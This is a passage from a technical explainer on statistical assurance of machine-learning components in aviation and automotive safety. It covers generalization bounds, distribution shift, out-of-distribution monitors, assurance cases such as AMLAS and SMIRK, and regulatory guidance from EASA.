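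In a further experiment, the consortium enlarged the training set with slightly rotated and shifted copies of the pictures. The cost on the test set fell until there were about 100,000 images and rose after that. Entering 1,000,000 as n instead of 60,000, the number of original pictures, would have cut the square-root term to about a quarter while the network was getting worse. The larger n would be wrong because copies of one picture are not independent examples, and neither are successive frames of one video.

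For the toy task, the MLEAP Consortium concluded that the bounds could not establish acceptable performance on unseen data. Its aviation cases included speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. In these cases, it found that bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones.

### Bounds for large models

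PAC-Bayes researchers had already shown that large networks can have non-vacuous bounds. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one by searching for the distribution Q that minimized the bound, and others did so by compressing trained networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* cites a compression bound from 2022 that limited the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, to 40.9 percent on ImageNet. Guessing among the 1,000 possible answers is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so this is a real achievement, but the bound is too high to support any safety objective.

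The same approach now extends to language models with billions of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to an existing model. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses whole models so well that, for a fixed amount of training data, the bound, like the test cost, falls as the models get larger. A model with more weights can have a tighter guarantee because the bound is determined by the length of the model's compressed description, which can be short even for a large network.

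*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives the clearest comparison with measured errors. Its models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion weights, judge whether another language model's output is safe. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and fits a small adaptation, so the description only has to include the adaptation. In its most compact form, the adaptation for a model with 32 layers takes about 80 bits (2 for each layer and 16 for a scale shared by all layers). LoRA, the standard method of adaptation, takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the paper's largest data set.

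The table below gives the error rates and their 95 percent bounds for one model with 8 billion weights. The last column gives the bound calculated from Hoeffding's one-sided inequality for the standard adaptation, assuming the team had held out a tenth of the examples and the error rate had stayed the same.

| Data set | Training examples | Standard: test error | Standard: PAC-Bayes bound | Compact: test error | Compact: PAC-Bayes bound | Standard: held-out bound |
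|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.097 | 1.000 | 0.158 | 0.360 | 0.235 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.107 | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.265 | 0.213 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.112 | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.135 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.148 |

With 300,000 examples, the bound for the compact adaptation is within 1 percentage point of its measured error. This is far tighter than any bound the MLEAP Consortium obtained in its clothing experiments, and it applies to the single fixed model that an operator would install. The same method would make the data requirement for the sign detector practical. Adapting a network that others had trained on different images, using 80 bits, would require about 219,000 independent images for the 0.012 tolerance instead of 77 billion. The guarantee holds only if the original network was not trained on any of those images.

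### Training bound or held-out test

Lamb and colleagues give two reasons for computing bounds from training data. Developers can use every example for both training and the guarantee, which matters when labelled safety data are scarce. The bounds also show how an adaptation's complexity affects generalization, whereas a held-out test gives the same result for adaptations with short and long descriptions if they make the same number of errors.

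Their own results weaken both arguments. Held-out bounds were tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds once the team set aside about 10 percent of the examples on the two small data sets and 1 percent on Aegis, and on BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 0.03 of each other. A held-out test can also certify the standard adaptation, for which the PAC-Bayes bound is worthless. This gives a better model and a lower bound on all four data sets, as the last column of the table shows. The standard adaptation's errors are slightly too low, because Lamb and colleagues report the version that did best on the test data. But on the smallest data set, its error would have to rise by more than 12 percentage points before the compact adaptation had the lower bound.

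The compact adaptation had a tighter bound than the standard adaptation in all 40 combinations of model, data set and cost, but also a higher test error, so a developer who chose between them by the bound would have picked the less accurate model every time. Choosing among versions of the compact adaptation by the bound worked nearly as well as using a validation set, with an average test error of 0.217 against 0.209. The difference was largest on the smallest data set, where the version chosen by the bound had an error of 0.204 and the one chosen by validation had an error of 0.168.

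A held-out test is better evidence for accepting a finished component whenever a team can spare the data. The number of test examples needed does not depend on how many weights the network has, and an assessor can check the calculation without knowing anything about the training. The difference in the number of examples needed is larger when the permitted failure rate is low. Even an 80-bit adaptation with no training errors would need about 292,000 encounters to meet the limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, nearly 20 times as many as the separate test.

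Training-data bounds are useful in narrower circumstances. One is when examples are so scarce that holding back even a tenth would spoil the model, and briefly adapting an existing network works well enough. Another is when developers have repeatedly adjusted a model after looking at their only test set. The ordinary test calculation then no longer holds, but a bound that covers the whole class does, provided the team fixed the class and the compression method before seeing any of the data.

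A team can also mix the two methods by using part of the data to choose the prior P and computing the bound on the rest. If it does no further training, Q equals P, the divergence is zero, and the method is essentially a held-out test. Further training on the second part is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than the divergence adds to the bound.

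## When the test data differ from operation

All the bounds so far assume that the test data follow the operating distribution. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector is wrong on 5 percent of daytime images and 25 percent of night images, and its requirement limits the expected error to 0.10. If 5 percent of the test images come from night driving, the test error is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.06

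and the detector passes. If 30 percent of real driving happens at night, the expected error is

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.11

and the detector breaks the limit. The National Academies warn that learning theory built on a single, unchanging distribution breaks down when the distribution changes, which they consider inevitable in real applications.

### Describing the operating domain

Engineers need a description of operation that they can compare with the test data to notice such a mismatch. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for writing one in aviation. Engineers list parameters of the environment (e.g. rain or brightness), of the aircraft's operation (e.g. altitude or roll angle) and of the system's health (e.g. whether a sensor has failed). They give each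 parameter a range and, where it matters, state how often its values occur over a given period.

The example is a learned component used during take-off, at Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Too few data exist from below sea level, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, and another part of the system must handle lower altitudes. Cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the specification must either exclude them or raise the limit. The ranges also allow combinations that never occur, such as an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, which is higher than any runway.

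A missing parameter is harder to notice. The same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air, so a model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot distinguish a hot day from a cold one. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for inputs that fall within every stated range but would have been outside the domain if engineers had listed the right parameters. Monitoring in service may miss these inputs because it checks only the listed parameters. The main defence is a thorough search for parameters during development.

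Listing only the range of conditions would not have revealed the problem with the pedestrian detector, because the test set and real driving both include day and night. The description also has to include how often each condition occurs and how long those frequencies should remain valid. Pai notes that a model's miss probability stays constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable.

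Engineers can also derive a domain from recordings. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded state xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new state x is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

and x belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Recordings that the team held back determine the threshold, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of legitimate states. If engineers know of states that do not belong, the method narrows the nearby functions until those states score below a set limit.

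Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose domains they already knew. With the threshold set to exclude 10 percent of legitimate states, over 99 percent of the states the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the test states inside the vertical domain and 46 percent inside the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either. The method also merges repeated records before drawing the region, so the result shows where the system has operated but not how often. Dangerous conditions stay in the domain if they appear in the recordings.

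Even data produced for a particular task may not match the task's domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The paper defines the domain by ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 training images in a public data set for this task were within those ranges.

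### Reweighting by condition

A team that knows the operating frequencies can correct the average without collecting new images. It measures the day and night errors separately and weights them by 0.70 and 0.30 to get the true average of 0.11. This is importance sampling applied to existing data. Each night image has weight 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each day image has weight 0.70/0.95 = 0.74.

The drawback is that a few night images now determine much of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision. For weights w that average 1, it is

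n_eff = n / (average of w²)

Here the average of w² is 0.05 × 6² + 0.95 × 0.74² ≈ 2.32, so 10,000 images have an effective size of about 4,300. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the effective size falls as the average squared weight rises. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same factor when the team fixes the numbers of day and night images in advance. For the tolerance of 0.012 used for the airport sign detector, the team would need about 61,100 images in this mix instead of 26,393. Collecting only night images would take far fewer extra images. If the team already has 26,393 images, about 3,600 more night images would restore the tolerance.

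Some bounds use only the largest weight and require more test images. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the allowance for chance grows linearly with that weight. Such an allowance typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a weight of 6 would require 36 times as many images. If the test set contains no night images, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

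The frequencies may also be wrong. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) limits the difference between the true expected error R and the reweighted one R_w:

|R − R_w| ≤ B (Δ_shift + Δ_w Δ_s)

B is the highest possible cost, which is 1 here. Δ_w is the average error in the weights, and Δ_s is half the difference between the highest and lowest error rates across conditions, or 0.10 for the pedestrian detector. If 35 percent of driving happens at night instead of 30 percent, Δ_w is also 0.10, and the bound on the discrepancy is 0.01. The actual discrepancy is also 0.01, since the true expected error is 0.12 instead of 0.11.

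Δ_shift is the change in the average error due to changes within the conditions. Suppose all the night test images came from lit streets, and the detector is wrong on 35 percent of night images from the mixture of lit and unlit roads in service. Δ_shift is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the expected error is 0.14. The team cannot detect this shift from the test data, so it would have to notice that street lighting matters and treat lit and unlit roads as separate conditions.

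If nobody knows the frequencies well, engineers can require the error limit to hold over a range of them. The detector's expected error is 0.05 + 0.20w, where w is the share of driving at night, so it meets the limit of 0.10 as long as w is at most 0.25. The contract can state this maximum for w as an assumption. The National Academies suggest a similar goal for training: keeping risk below the tolerance for every distribution of scenarios in a given range. They add that a single model robust enough for the whole range may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. For the detector to meet the limit with up to 40 percent night driving, its night error would have to fall from 0.25 to 0.175.

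### A bound for a changed distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error on a new distribution without assuming that anyone knows the weights. Let S be the distribution of the test data and T the operating distribution. For every model h in a family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the expected error in operation.
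- ε_S(h) is the expected error on data like the test set, which an ordinary test can estimate.
- d(S, T) measures how differently the two distributions could affect models in H. For each pair of models, take the probability that they disagree under S and under T. The largest difference between these probabilities, doubled, is d.
- λ is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single model in H could achieve.

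The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ. In operation, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can be at most ½ d higher in operation than in the test.

For the pedestrian detector, suppose that H contains two models that agree on every day image and disagree on every night image. They disagree on 5 percent of test images and 30 percent of operational ones, so ½ d is 0.25. The bound is then 0.06 + 0.25 + λ, or at least 0.31, although the true error is 0.11. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for a model that is wrong on every night image, which could have a test error of only 0.05 and an operating error of 0.30.

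The divergence d has the advantage that developers can estimate it from unlabelled images. They train a classifier to distinguish test images from operational ones, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. (An earlier bound in the same paper uses the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples.) However, finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, and a weaker one makes the two distributions look more alike than they are. The bound also needs a margin for chance:

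4 √( [2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m )

where v is the VC dimension of H and m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution. Even for a linear rule on ten measurements, with 100,000 images from each distribution and a δ of 0.001, this margin is about 0.21.

Developers cannot measure λ without labels from operation. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind inevitably contain a term like λ, and that estimating it usually requires at least some labelled data from the new distribution. To put an upper limit on λ, a team must put an upper limit on some model's error in operation, and with enough labelled data to do that, it could test its own detector directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining when a transfer to new conditions can succeed than for showing that a particular detector is safe.

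### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Burton's contract guarantees nothing about inputs that break its assumptions. A runtime monitor can enforce some of those assumptions by rejecting inputs that look unfamiliar, so rejection becomes a third possible result alongside right and wrong answers. The contract must then also limit how often the monitor may accept an unsuitable input or reject a suitable one, and specify what the system does after a rejection. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call checking inputs against the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data.

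An input can be unfamiliar to a model for several reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how developers trained it. Comparing new images with the training data might catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it would not catch a sign that the model failed to learn even though it appears often in the training data.

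Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for their runway detector:

- A domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted ranges.
- An image monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges are within the usual range of the training images.
- A model monitor checks whether values inside the network resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

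On 2,212 synthetic test images, the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent. The three monitors together rejected about half of these errors, leaving errors on 10.5 percent of all images. They also rejected 31.1 percent of all images despite correct detector results. Among the accepted images, 17.7 percent were still wrong, hardly better than without monitors. Halving the undetected errors is a real gain if the pilot can safely take over after every rejection, but the monitors achieve very little if the requirement limits the error rate among accepted images.

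Dario and colleagues also altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. The domain monitor could not notice these changes, so they used only the other two:

| Test images | Detector wrong | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 1% | 67% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 28% | 21% |
| Light noise | 32% | 0% | 68% |
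| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Each percentage is a share of all images in its row. Across the alterations, the detector's error rate rose from 20 percent to between 24 and 82 percent. These figures measure the detector's sensitivity to artificial damage, not how much its performance drops between testing and flight. The data set also includes real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images.

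The monitors' performance varied as much as the detector's. They rejected almost every noisy image, including the many that the detector read correctly, but accepted most of its errors under medium frosted blur. Engineers therefore need evidence of the monitor's error rate in each condition. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are outside the domain, the detector's error rate inside it is 0.0005, and the total must stay below 0.001. If every out-of-domain input that the monitor accepts leads to an error, the monitor may accept at most about 5 percent of them. A team could show this with 95 percent confidence if the monitor rejected 59 out-of-domain inputs in a row. The test is short, but the inputs would have to be representative of the unfamiliar things the system will meet, which the team has trouble anticipating. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to check both the model and its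 monitor during operation.

### Is robustness a separate property?

Researchers usually test robustness, meaning how well a model copes with disturbed or abnormal inputs, separately from its ordinary accuracy. The National Academies list it among the qualities that evaluation should cover beyond accuracy. Pai argues that, for safety purposes, a failure on an abnormal input shows that engineers did not define the domain and its input distribution properly. Aviation guidelines take the same view of conventional software, where they treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. Pai proposes including abnormal inputs in the operating distribution and dividing the expected error into two parts:

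R = R_r + R_g

R_r covers failures due to a lack of robustness, and R_g covers the remaining failures on new inputs. Pai leaves the method of calculating R_r to future work, but suggests basing it on how often abnormal inputs occur and cause failures. For the runway detector, if heavy noise affected 1 percent of images, R_r would be 0.01 × 0.816 = 0.008 and R_g would be 0.99 × 0.202 = 0.200. An advantage of this accounting is that it shows how much a lack of robustness contributes to the hazard. In this example, eliminating all errors under heavy noise, where the error rate is 82 percent, would lower the average error rate only from 0.208 to 0.200.

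The calculation depends on the figure of 1 percent, which is invented here and might be hard for a real team to establish. A separate robustness test does not need that figure. Separate tests are also the practical way to measure the 0.816, since a representative set of 1,000 images would include only about ten with heavy noise. The two approaches are therefore compatible if the team takes the error rate in each abnormal condition from robustness tests and the frequency of that condition from the domain description. The artificial disturbance must also resemble the real one. The National Academies point out that simple changes to an image often cannot represent real shifts such as a change in the weather.

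Pai's accounting works less well for adversarial inputs, which somebody has deliberately altered to mislead the model. Their frequency depends on the attacker's choices, so engineers can't reliably estimate it from past data. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit on the error rate for these inputs, like the one for low sun, even if engineers expect them to be rare.

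## How the results feed verification, validation and the assurance case

The error limit that engineers set during the architecture phase determines what data a team collects, which model it keeps and what the installed component has to achieve. EASA and Daedalean organised this work for aviation into the W-shaped process. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) explains each step and applies the process to a camera system that guides light aircraft towards a runway. The usual V-shaped process has one low point, where people write code and build hardware. The W adds a second because developers train and verify a model on development computers, then convert it for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

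### From the requirement to the installed component

| Step | What the early requirement determines | What sends work back |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Conditions to cover, number of independent examples, accuracy of labels | A condition is missing or has the wrong frequency |
| Learning process management | Evaluation cost and its limit, candidate types of model | No candidate suits the amount of data |
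| Model training | Score needed on the validation set | No version reaches the score |
| Learning process verification | Limit on the held-out test set | Systematic errors, or a test error far above the training error |
| Model implementation | Permitted time and memory | The converted model is too slow or too large |
| Inference model verification and integration | Limit for the model on its target hardware | Conversion adds errors, or other software fails to filter them |
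| Independent data and learning verification | Domain that the data must match | Test data leaked into training, or the domain description was wrong |
| Requirements verification | Limits for the component and the system | The whole component fails although the model passed |

The team chooses the evaluation cost and its limit before training, and must keep records showing that neither changed between experiments. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If that team cannot tell whether a snow-covered sign belongs in the set, the domain description is ambiguous and needs revising.

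Developers normally evaluate only one trained model on the test set. Cima and colleagues correct the wording of an earlier EASA and Daedalean report on this point, and stress that the cycle of training and comparing models does not use the test set. They allow developers to evaluate several models on it, but only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate the guarantee.

It is normal to return to an earlier step. For example, if the test reveals a bias, a team may collect more training data. It then has to repeat every later step, and it needs new test images if developers have studied the ones the model got wrong.

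Conversion to the target hardware can invalidate earlier results. Engineers often store the weights with fewer digits, remove some of them, or replace the graphics processor with a specialised chip. If this raises the airport sign detector's miss rate from 10 to 13 percent and the images are independent, the chance of not confirming a sign rises from 0.5 to 2.7 in 10,000, which exceeds the limit of 2 in 10,000. An easy first check, which needs no further labels, is to run the original and converted networks on the same images of signs. If the networks disagree on 0.5 percent of the images, conversion cannot have raised the miss rate across the whole set by more than half a percentage point.

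The sign detector's error limit also depends on speed, because it assumes the component can process 12 images in the time available. If the installed processor handles only 9, and the component still needs 6 detections, a 10 percent miss rate leaves 83 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. The network is as accurate as before, but meeting the limit engineers derived for it is no longer enough to meet the safety objective.

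System validation then has to recheck the assumptions in the hazard analysis. The limit for each sign assumed two No Entry signs per flight. At airports where aircraft pass six, the same safety objective allows only 0.67 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, so a detector that just met the original limit would fail three times as often as the objective allows, and the requirement itself would have to be revisited.

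### What the evidence has to support

An assurance case must connect these records to a claim about safety. AMLAS, the University of York's process, provides a pattern of claims and evidence for each stage of development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of images, report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1 percent, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

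They replace these three requirements with one: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single kind of object, this score is the area under the precision-recall curve. They say that developers must justify the figure. This is necessary because a detector can pass the model's test and still fail the component's first requirement. For example, a detector that finds exactly 90 percent of stop signs and never reports a false one scores 0.90, but no confidence threshold will make it find 95 percent.

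Stage 3 of AMLAS concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, developers have to cover every feasible combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects hiding it. The levels listed for these factors give 1,728 combinations. Developers would need 59 error-free trials per combination, or about 102,000 in all, to show with 95 percent confidence for each combination that the detector misses fewer than 5 percent of signs. A few images of each combination can support a claim that the data cover the domain, but not a claim about the error rate in every part of it.

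In stage 4, developers train candidate models, compare them on internal test data and record why they chose one. Stage 5 is independent verification with data that the developers have not seen. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be challenging, so they expect difficult cases to be over-represented. This helps testers find faults, but it makes the measured error rate a poor estimate of the expected error. The measured rate is usually too high, though it can be too low if the errors occur in a condition that nobody thought difficult. To estimate the expected error, a team needs either known weights for the test cases or a second, representative test set.

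In Stage 6, which covers installation and use, developers repeat the verification tests on the target hardware and plan how to monitor the component in service. Paterson and colleagues report that users of a system supporting prostate cancer diagnosis found a hazard that its designers had not listed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team returned to the hazard analysis because an evaluation cost that scored only the diagnosis would have counted this result as correct.

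Burton arranges evidence by its role in the argument, in four categories:

- direct measurements of the component's failure rate;
- tests of particular weaknesses, such as clustered errors or sensitivity to small changes;
- evidence that monitors and other measures catch errors during operation;
- design changes that make errors less likely, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain.

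Burton connects the first two categories to the requirement through validation targets, a term from ISO 21448. A validation target is a value that a piece of evidence has to reach:

E(S, M) ≥ VT

S is a sample of inputs that meet the contract's assumptions, M is the model or component, E is the measurement and VT is the target. A monitor has a similar target for diagnostic coverage, the share of errors it detects. Burton's example is a pedestrian detector from *Structuring validation targets of a machine learning function applied to automated driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018). It has to recognise every pedestrian within a critical range often enough in any sequence of N images. Plausibility checks may catch many of its false alarms. If nothing catches its misses, the model needs a stricter target for them.

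Meeting every target does not prove that the component meets its acceptance criterion. Burton describes this last step as inductive and wants the "leap of faith" to be as small as possible, but gives no formula for its size. A team could meet ten targets that all depend on the same unrepresentative data, so the number of targets met is a poor guide to the strength of the argument.

### One argument and its weak points

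*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* replaces part of that leap with arithmetic. Its top claim is that a component misses a stop sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Four pieces of evidence support it:

- Test results put an upper limit m on the network's miss rate within its operating domain, German public roads.
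- A monitor warns of at least 30 percent of the misses.
- Experts estimate that 0.05 percent of use falls outside the domain. Half of those cases are trips abroad, and satellite positioning detects 99 percent of these, so the car recognises 49.5 percent of all use outside the domain.
- At most 0.1 percent of the test labels are wrong.

If the network misses every sign in undetected use outside the domain, the claim holds when

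m (1 − 0.0005)(1 − 0.30) + 0.0005 (1 − 0.495) ≤ 0.002

The published formula leaves out one product, but this changes the result by less than one in a million. The largest acceptable m is about 0.0025. Subtracting 0.001 for wrong labels leaves 0.0015, so at the required confidence of 99.99 percent, the network may miss at most roughly 105 signs in 100,000 test images.

The expert estimate is easy to challenge, and no number of test images from German roads can correct it. If 0.4 percent of use were outside the domain instead of 0.05 percent, the undetected part alone would exceed 0.2 percent, and even a perfect network could not satisfy the claim.

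A monitor that gave a warning on every image would catch every miss and satisfy the claim, so the requirement also needs a limit on unnecessary warnings. After each retraining, the team has to remeasure the share of misses that the monitor catches, even when the network has improved, because retraining changes which errors remain. If it removes mainly the misses that the monitor used to catch, that share falls below 30 percent.

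The confidence level is also slightly too high. The limits on the miss rate and the monitor's detection rate each hold with 99.99 percent confidence, which guarantees only 99.98 percent confidence that both hold. A much larger problem is that the claim concerns single images, while the hazard involves a car driving through a junction. Someone still has to show how misses on successive images combine.

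Kläs and colleagues pair the numerical argument with a second argument that the team has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Without the second argument, a team that had met the 0.2 percent limit could leave an easily corrected fault in place.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi proposed in 2024 using subjective logic to express doubt about a metric. An opinion in subjective logic consists of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. Suppose a test gives a belief of 0.99 that the miss rate is within its limit, with an uncertainty of 0.01. If engineers give a probability of only 0.9 that the test measures what matters in service, the usual discounting rule multiplies the belief by 0.9, reducing it to 0.891, and raises the uncertainty to 0.109. More test images could never raise the belief above 0.9. A team can use this calculation to tell when to stop collecting images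 and investigate the metric instead, although the 0.9 is a judgement that two assessors may well make differently.

### Pedestrian braking in a simulator

Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It operates on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image and tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction is poor, because the image is then probably unlike the training data.

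On the internal test data, the results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% |

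(The written requirement allows only 1 percent of such runs, not 3, but SMIRK passes either way.)

Without the autoencoder, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections because the test included objects that were new to it. Borg and colleagues had chosen its confidence threshold using data on which it met the limit, but the only objects other than pedestrians in that data were cylinders. The internal test added cones and spheres, and the detector misclassified many of them as pedestrians. The autoencoder rejected them all. Engineers from another company then tested the component on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. The false detection rate was 0.21 percent without the autoencoder and 0.015 percent with it.

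Braking would still be the correct response to some of these false detections. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the true one too little, even when the box contained part of a pedestrian. Children at long range produced many such cases in the independent test.

The detector's miss rate is low on average but much higher for pedestrians at the edge of the picture. In 778 of the 139,526 internal test images, the pedestrian's box touched the edge, as happens when someone is entering the camera's view. The detector missed 22 percent of these people, or 24 percent with the autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, these images account for 169 of its 191 misses. If a 7 percent limit had applied to this group as well as to the average, the detector would have failed and gone back for further development.

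SMIRK also never reconsiders an object it has rejected as unfamiliar. This rule suits a domain with only one object and prevents braking for a cone that briefly resembles a person. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian before braking starts, later images cannot correct the mistake. The error rate per image therefore has to be judged together with this rule.

The independent test set also has less variety than its large number of images suggests. It contains only three computer-generated pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Borg and colleagues define the domain by the eight figures they took from the simulator's catalogue, so this is reasonable evidence for SMIRK as specified, but very weak evidence for real streets. If three people were a random sample of all pedestrians and the detector handled all three, it could still fail on as many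 as 63 percent of pedestrians, at 95 percent confidence.

For the system tests, Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. They also planned a second version of each scenario with slightly different numbers. Even 50 successes in 50 independent, representative runs would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 6 percent of cases, so these tests are better suited to finding faults in how the radar, networks and brakes work together than to estimating failure rates.

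### Landing guidance for light aircraft

Daedalean's landing system reached flight tests. One neural network finds runways in the camera image, and a second extracts the geometry of the chosen runway. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from that geometry and smooths the result over time. The operating domain covers daylight approaches to a marked, hard runway between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, with at least 4 kilometres of visibility and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft's angle of approach, pitch and roll must also be within set limits.

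In March 2021, Daedalean and the FAA flew two flights with eighteen approaches in Florida, to some runways that were in the training data and some that were not. Balduzzi and colleagues, who are Daedalean's own engineers, report that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The FAA published their report in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022), but the report does not set FAA policy.

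Eighteen approaches are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they were independent and none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 15 percent at 95 percent confidence. Numerical evidence of a low rate therefore has to come from recorded images, analysis of how errors persist over time, and generalization bounds, though the MLEAP Consortium later found such bounds inconclusive for deep networks. The flights are useful because they expose the system to conditions that its designers may have left out. On the second flight, for example, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made the images darker than the scene looked to the people on board.

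Flight tests can also reveal errors outside the networks. The system estimates distance by comparing the runway's apparent width with its true width, which comes from a database. If the database width is 10 percent too large, the estimated distance will also be about 10 percent too large, however accurately the network finds the runway's edges.

Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses, advising a pilot and landing an aircraft with no pilot. The same measured errors can support a safety claim for the first use but not the second, since a pilot who sees the runway may notice wrong guidance. Reusing the system without a pilot would require a new hazard analysis and probably a lower error limit, even if its weights were unchanged.

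### Formal proofs beside statistics

A statistical test samples inputs, while a formal proof covers every input in a defined region. The property usually proved is local robustness, which means that every image within a distance ε of a given image x receives the same answer. Such a proof rules out rare failures inside the region that a test might miss. It does not show that the answer is correct, and it does not apply to images further away.

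In the 2023 *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. The project used these and supporting statistical methods to assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. Paterson and colleagues agree that the tools do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

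Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence. They draw test images at random from the operating distribution and count an image as a success only if the network is right and a proof shows that no disturbance up to ε changes the answer. The exact binomial limit, applied to the number of failures, then bounds how often the network is wrong when each input may suffer the worst such disturbance. This bound is pessimistic because some proofs will fail even though the network is robust, and it is useful only if ε describes disturbances that occur in operation, such as sensor noise.

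### What rules and standards ask for

Aviation is adding numerical evidence to process-based software rules such as DO-178C. In the second issue of its Concept Paper, published in 2024, EASA asks for quantifiable generalization guarantees, along with controls on data, training and verification, for learned components that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance, so applicants are not legally required to follow it. In November 2025 EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which would turn such guidance into detailed specifications with accepted ways of complying.

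A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE is writing the aviation industry's own standard, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2021 Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022, but it was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Its working title describes it as a process standard, and it mainly concerns how developers specify, train and verify a learned component.

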